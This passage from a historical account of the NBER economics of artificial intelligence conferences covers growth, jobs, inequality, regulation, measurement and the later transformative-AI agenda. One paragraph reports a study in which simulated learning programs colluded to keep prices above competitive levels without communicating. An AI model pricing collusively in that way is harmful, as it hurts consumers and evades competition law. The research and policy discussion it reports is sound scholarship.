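Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote in the conference draft that growth "is constrained" in this way, but changed this to "may be constrained" in the published abstract. The more cautious wording is better because the result depends on how poorly tasks replace one another. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected gains for 65 US industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Baumol's effect stayed small in their model when buyers could switch easily enough between industries' products, or when workers and capital could move freely.

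Charles Jones still held to the main idea in 2026, when he argued in *AI and Our Economic Future* that automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but that "weak links" will probably slow the acceleration. He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

### Jobs and income

Autor and Salomons tested whether productivity growth destroys jobs, a prospect they called the "robocalypse". Using long-run data on 19 countries, they compared productivity and employment first by industry and then for whole countries. According to the NBER's summary, employment in an industry reliably fell as that industry became more productive, but a country's total employment generally grew as its productivity rose.

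Both can be true because higher productivity makes people richer and they spend the extra income elsewhere. Other industries created more jobs than were lost. Workers moved out of farming, mining and manufacturing into services, which employ a larger share of highly skilled people, so demand shifted towards skilled labour.

This was among the strongest evidence presented in Toronto, but it covers productivity growth from all causes, during a period when machine learning played almost no part. It would be a poor guide to the effects of a technology that also automated the service jobs.

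Betsey Stevenson, the discussant, separated two questions. Agrawal and colleagues quote her as asking whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time if robots take their jobs, and whether income can be shared in a fair and stable way. Korinek and Stiglitz addressed the second question. In an ideal economy, people could sign contracts in advance so that an invention left nobody worse off. In practice nobody can buy insurance against every future invention, and moving money from winners to losers is costly.

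Suppose an invention raises its owners' income by 10 and lowers wages by 4. The owners could pay the workers 4 and still be 6 ahead. But if taxes and administration use up more than 60% of the money the government transfers, the owners would have to give up more than their entire gain to compensate the workers fully. The invention would then leave workers poorer even though it raised total income.

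Korinek and Stiglitz identified two ways AI can increase inequality. Innovators may keep a surplus for themselves, or their inventions may reduce the demand for some kinds of labour. They discussed taxes and shorter patents as remedies. Shorter patents would lower prices sooner and pass some of the innovators' gains to workers as consumers. Korinek and Stiglitz expected artificial general intelligence to increase inequality further.

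### Whether anything stays reserved for people

Kahneman was supposed to comment on Camerer's paper but spent much of his time on whether machines would replace people. He directly challenged the organisers' idea of judgment, which he preferred to call "evaluation", and said he did not see why it should be reserved for humans.

Kahneman argued that people are "noisy", meaning that they often respond differently when shown the same thing twice. He cited studies in which clinicians made many predictions and researchers then built a simple equation to imitate each clinician. The equation predicted outcomes better than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's reasoning without the random variation. He inferred that a program that had observed a person's choices could choose better for that person than they could themselves. According to the rough transcript posted by Equitable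 Growth, he added that this was possible "even without AI".

This would undermine the organisers' assumption that only humans can judge. A program that had followed the woman in the example through several jobs might predict better than she could whether a hectic one would suit her. But it would need choices to learn from, and removing noise does not correct mistakes that a person makes consistently. When Gans posted the video as *Kahneman on AI versus Humans*, a reader noted that people in a recent emergency in Las Vegas had carried the wounded in taxis and trucks without seat belts. The reader doubted that a robot would have allowed this if it had never encountered such a situation.

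Patrick Francois, the discussant of the growth paper, gave an answer that holds even if Kahneman was right about what machines will be able to do. Agrawal and colleagues quote him as saying that if machines were better at everything, human work would become "the almost political task of managing the machines", because somebody must set their goals.

Francois connected this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Suppose three equal groups are choosing whether machines should put growth, leisure or the environment first. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers leisure, then the environment, then growth, and the third prefers the environment, then growth, then leisure. A majority then prefers growth to leisure, leisure to the environment, and the environment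 to growth. A noise-free program could predict every one of these preferences and still not find a winner, because the groups would still disagree with one another.

Managing the machines in this sense may not provide many jobs, because it is closer to voting than to employment and would not by itself pay anyone a wage. Francois therefore also asked who would own the machines and how long the owners should keep collecting the profits.

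## From the meeting to a book and an annual series

By 26 September 2017, when Cowen linked to the recordings of the Toronto talks, Gans had also set up a website to collect research on the economics of AI. The book came out in May 2019, 20 months after the meeting, and only half of its chapters came from papers on the programme.

### How the book differed from the programme

The 2019 volume has 24 chapters. Twelve grew out of papers on the programme, although Varian alone wrote one that the programme had listed under both his name and Carl Shapiro's. Six more are by people who went to Toronto as discussants or policy panellists. The remaining six, which were not on the programme, are by Acemoglu and Restrepo; James Bessen; Furman; Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo; Raj and Seamans; and Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl. Agrawal and colleagues explain in the introduction that they added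 this work because its ideas had come up in the general discussion.

| Part of the book | From papers on the programme | By discussants and panellists | Not on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a general purpose technology | Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson; Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb; Cockburn, Henderson and Stern | Taddy; Trajtenberg | Agrawal, McHale and Oettl |
| Growth, jobs and inequality | Aghion, Jones and Jones; Sachs; Korinek and Stiglitz | Stevenson; Goolsbee; Cowen | Acemoglu and Restrepo; Bessen; Furman |
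| Machine learning and regulation | Varian; Tucker; Goldfarb and Trefler | Jin | Galasso and Luo |
| Machine learning and economics | Athey; Milgrom and Tadelis; Camerer | None | Raj and Seamans |

Each part of the book has three chapters that came from the programme's papers. The part on growth, jobs and inequality is the longest, with nine chapters, because the organisers added six more.

The book leaves out two of the meeting's papers. Joel Mokyr published his, on the history of innovation, in the journal *Explorations in Economic History* in 2018. Autor and Salomons's paper was one of the meeting's few large studies of what had happened to jobs. They had already presented it at a European Central Bank forum in June 2017, and the bank included it in the forum's proceedings. Trajtenberg and Stevenson, who discussed the two papers in Toronto, have chapters in the book. Seven other discussants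 have comments, but Dave Donaldson and Susan Dynarski, who discussed trade and income distribution, have nothing in the book.

### The agenda

Some of the added chapters filled gaps in the argument about jobs. Autor and Salomons had found that employment in an industry fell as the industry became more productive. Bessen pointed to textiles, steel and cars, where automation had led to strong job growth because it made the products cheaper and people bought far more of them. If machines halve the labour in each yard of cloth, the industry needs more workers only if sales more than double. Whether AI destroys jobs in an industry therefore depends partly on how much more customers would buy at a lower price.

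The chapters on regulation deal mostly with data. Varian, who worked for a large technology firm, argued that more data brings diminishing returns. The accuracy of predictions rises only with the square root of the amount of data, so doubling the accuracy takes four times the data. He also thought most companies lacked people who could analyse data more than they lacked data. If he was right, large technology firms have less of a lasting advantage than regulators feared. Judith Chevalier, his discussant, considered whether competition law should treat some data as an essential facility, which a firm may have to share with its rivals. She warned that sharing might lower prices now but could weaken the incentive to innovate, and she expected innovation to matter more to consumers.

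Catherine Tucker and Ginger Zhe Jin wrote about privacy. Tucker noted that data can outlast the purpose for which someone gave it and can reveal things about other people, as genetic data does about relatives. Jin was mainly concerned that firms do not bear the full cost of the risks they take with people's data. Outsiders cannot see how a firm handles the data, the harm may take years to appear, and victims struggle to trace it to a particular firm.

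Galasso and Luo asked who should pay when an AI system injures someone. As machines become more autonomous, their users can do less to prevent accidents, so more of the liability is likely to move to the manufacturer. But Galasso and Luo thought users should keep some of it while they still have to supervise the machines, because otherwise they would have less reason to stay alert.

The last part of the book is about economists' own work. Susan Athey expected machine learning to have a dramatic effect on economics within a short time. It helps economists choose which variables to include when there are many, but it does not by itself show whether one thing causes another. Mara Lederman, her discussant, added that algorithms increasingly make the decisions that economists study. If a hotel's software raises prices whenever it predicts a busy weekend, high prices will coincide with full rooms,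 and an economist who does not know about the software might conclude that guests do not mind paying more.

The introduction is cautious about how much the participants agreed on. "To the extent there is consensus", Agrawal and colleagues wrote, it was about which questions to ask. These concerned AI's potential as a general purpose technology and what that would mean for growth and inequality. The organisers found two other themes running through the book, which were how regulation would speed up or slow down the spread of AI and how AI would change economics. They also listed questions that standard economic models of technology do not cover well:

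- how people find meaning if AI replaces work with leisure
- what economists can contribute to the debate over robot taxes and universal basic income
- how the spread of a technology affects politics, and how politics affects its spread

Most of these are subjects for research that no single study could settle, and the organisers wrote, "We don't have answers yet". A student looking for a thesis topic would do better with the individual chapters. Those by Sachs and Tucker, for example, both end with lists of open questions.

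### What the critics found missing

One critic, Cowen, wrote a chapter of the book. His "Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence" covers questions about consumers, poor countries and politics.

Cowen pointed out that people who lose pay to robots also buy things that robots have made cheaper. Whether they end up better off depends on which goods get cheaper. If a woman's pay falls by 5% and the price of everything she buys falls by 8%, she can afford about 3% more. But if that 8% fall covers only half of her spending, perhaps because her rent stays the same, she can afford about 1% less.

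Cowen also speculated that AI might hurt developing countries much more than rich ones. Companies move production abroad to save on wages, and automation gives them less reason to do so. The meeting's participants were badly placed to pursue this question because of where they worked. Politics was less neglected than Cowen's title suggests. Trajtenberg warned in his chapter that a sharp split between winners and losers could threaten democracy if it coincided with the political divide.

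Raj and Seamans had a more basic complaint, that economists lacked the data to answer most of the book's questions. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, had produced the most complete study of AI adoption, but academics could not access the underlying data. Data on robots were better but incomplete. The main source, the International Federation of Robotics, left out industrial robots built for a single purpose, gave little detail about robots in warehouses or services, and often combined regions.

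Agrawal and colleagues added in the introduction that AI has no equivalent of horsepower. If a new computer costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, statisticians can record that as a fall in the price of computing. They had no comparable measure of AI's quality, so they could not work out how quickly AI was getting cheaper.

The US Census Bureau has filled part of this gap since September 2023, when it began asking firms about AI in its fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% that autumn to nearly 10% in August 2025. Raj and Seamans wanted this kind of public record, but a yes-or-no answer shows little about how much a firm relies on AI, because a bank that uses it for every loan counts the same as a café that uses it to write menus.

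Researchers have often turned to companies for more detailed data. Juan Mateos-Garcia of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, attended the third Toronto conference in 2019 and wrote about it in *The Economics of AI Today*, an article in The Gradient. Several of the papers he heard used data from LinkedIn or Uber. He worried that other researchers could not check such results, and that the companies might control which findings came out.

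Economists can now say roughly how many American firms use AI, but measuring AI's effect on the economy is harder, and they still disagree about how to count what those firms gain from it. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, opens a 2026 NBER book and describes a chapter in which Coyle and Poquiz propose broader measures of welfare and faster data collection to close the "AI measurement gap".

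### From one meeting to a series

The Sloan Foundation (2018) gave the NBER $914,250 to turn the meeting into a series. The organisers planned three more annual conferences and training for more than 90 early-career researchers. They expected to commission more than 50 papers for the conferences. Tucker joined Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb as an organiser.

The training began with a one-day workshop in Toronto on 12 September 2018. According to the NBER programme (2018), Agrawal opened it with a session on the role of a research agenda. Goldfarb, Benjamin Jones, Gans and Brynjolfsson then each taught for about an hour. Jones covered growth and Gans covered prediction and judgment, as in their 2017 papers, so students learned parts of the agenda eight months before the book appeared. In the afternoon the students gave presentations, and all five teachers commented.

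The second conference followed over the next two days, in the same room of the same hotel as the first. The NBER programme lists 21 presentations, compared with 14 papers the year before, and some speakers shared a slot. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Furman were on this programme but not the first. The organisers also set aside 45 minutes for data, with Seamans among the speakers.

Algorithmic collusion, the "economist catnip" of the first meeting, returned too. Emilio Calvano and three colleagues presented "Q-Learning to Cooperate". In the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The result was at least a warning of what was possible, and competition authorities could not easily dismiss it.

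Gillian Hadfield spoke about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. She compared it to incomplete contracts, which economists had studied for decades. Nobody can write down every goal and exception for a machine, just as no employment contract can list everything an employer might want.

In 2017 Trajtenberg, Korinek and Stiglitz had asked who would suffer from AI and whether it might become politically unacceptable. Mateos-Garcia found such questions "largely absent" from the third meeting, on 26 and 27 September 2019, and considered this a loss. He also wanted economists to study what happens when AI makes mistakes or when workers ignore its advice. One paper at the 2019 conference found that Boston's restaurant inspectors often did not follow an algorithm's recommendations, even though these were better than the inspectors' own rankings. Most large-scale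 models left such problems out and assumed that AI would raise productivity once firms had made the right investments.

The conference moved to Zoom in 2020. The Sloan Foundation (2021) gave $289,788 for the autumn 2022 conference, which was to focus on national security, infrastructure and health. That is slightly less than a third of the 2018 grant, so the foundation's support per conference stayed roughly the same.

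### Transformative AI

The 2019 volume had treated artificial general intelligence as a side issue. On 18 and 19 September 2025, the NBER held a separate workshop at Stanford University that took something close to it as the starting assumption. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek organised the workshop, and Sloan and Microsoft funded it. Brynjolfsson asked the authors to "suspend disbelief" and imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The phrase refers to millions of AI systems that match or surpass the world's best minds at almost every kind of mental work and run 10 to 100 times faster.

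Agrawal began by reading out parts of Kahneman's 2017 talk. Kahneman had attacked the organisers' idea that judgment would remain a human job, but Agrawal and his co-editors now called his remarks "remarkably prescient". Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's workshop paper also moved on from their earlier focus on AI lowering the cost of prediction. In their new model, AI supplies "genius on demand", pushes the most creative people towards more novel problems and may replace routine knowledge workers entirely.

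The organisers had called the 2017 meeting to find an agenda, but this time the agenda came first. Korinek was already describing it in 2024 in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an NBER article about his research. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set out the finished version in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), which *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, published in 2026.

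They define transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average, according to Irving Wladawsky-Berger's blog (2025). Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and equipment cannot account for. If it had usually grown by 1% a year, AI would count as transformative once growth reached 3% to 5%. Even a machine that outperformed people at everything would not qualify if bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy kept productivity growth below the threshold.

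The agenda, which the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) lists in full in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*, has 21 questions under nine headings. It still covers growth, innovation, income distribution and what will hold growth back. The search for meaning without work, which the 2019 introduction had grouped with topics that didn't fit elsewhere, now has its own heading. Trade has been broadened into "geoeconomics", which includes global security and the balance of power between countries. Two subjects are largely new: how to weigh AI's economic benefits against catastrophic and existential risks, and how societies can prepare for a crisis such as sudden mass unemployment.

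None of the 21 questions is about privacy, legal liability or how economists do their own research, topics that together took up much of the second half of the 2019 volume. These topics matter for the AI that firms already use, though they may seem minor compared with the prospect of far more capable AI.

The workshop's book, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2026), came out on 4 September 2026, less than a year after the event. At least 11 of its authors had been on the 2017 programme. One of them, Charles Jones, calculated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk that AI wipes out humanity. He based this on what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, and got more than 1% of GDP a year in most cases and about 16% in his main estimate. His figure comes close to a policy recommendation, although the editors state that the book contains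 none, as the NBER requires.

The annual Toronto conference has stayed closer to AI already in use. For its tenth meeting, on 23 and 24 September 2026, the NBER called for papers on AI in China and how it compares with the rest of the world, on subjects such as adoption, trade, inequality and regulation. The NBER's website lists the meeting as *Economics of Artificial Intelligence, Fall 2026* (2026), and it very probably went ahead as planned. The four organisers were the same as in 2018, but they no longer relied on invitations and half-finished ideas. Anyone could submit a paper if it was complete by 4 June.
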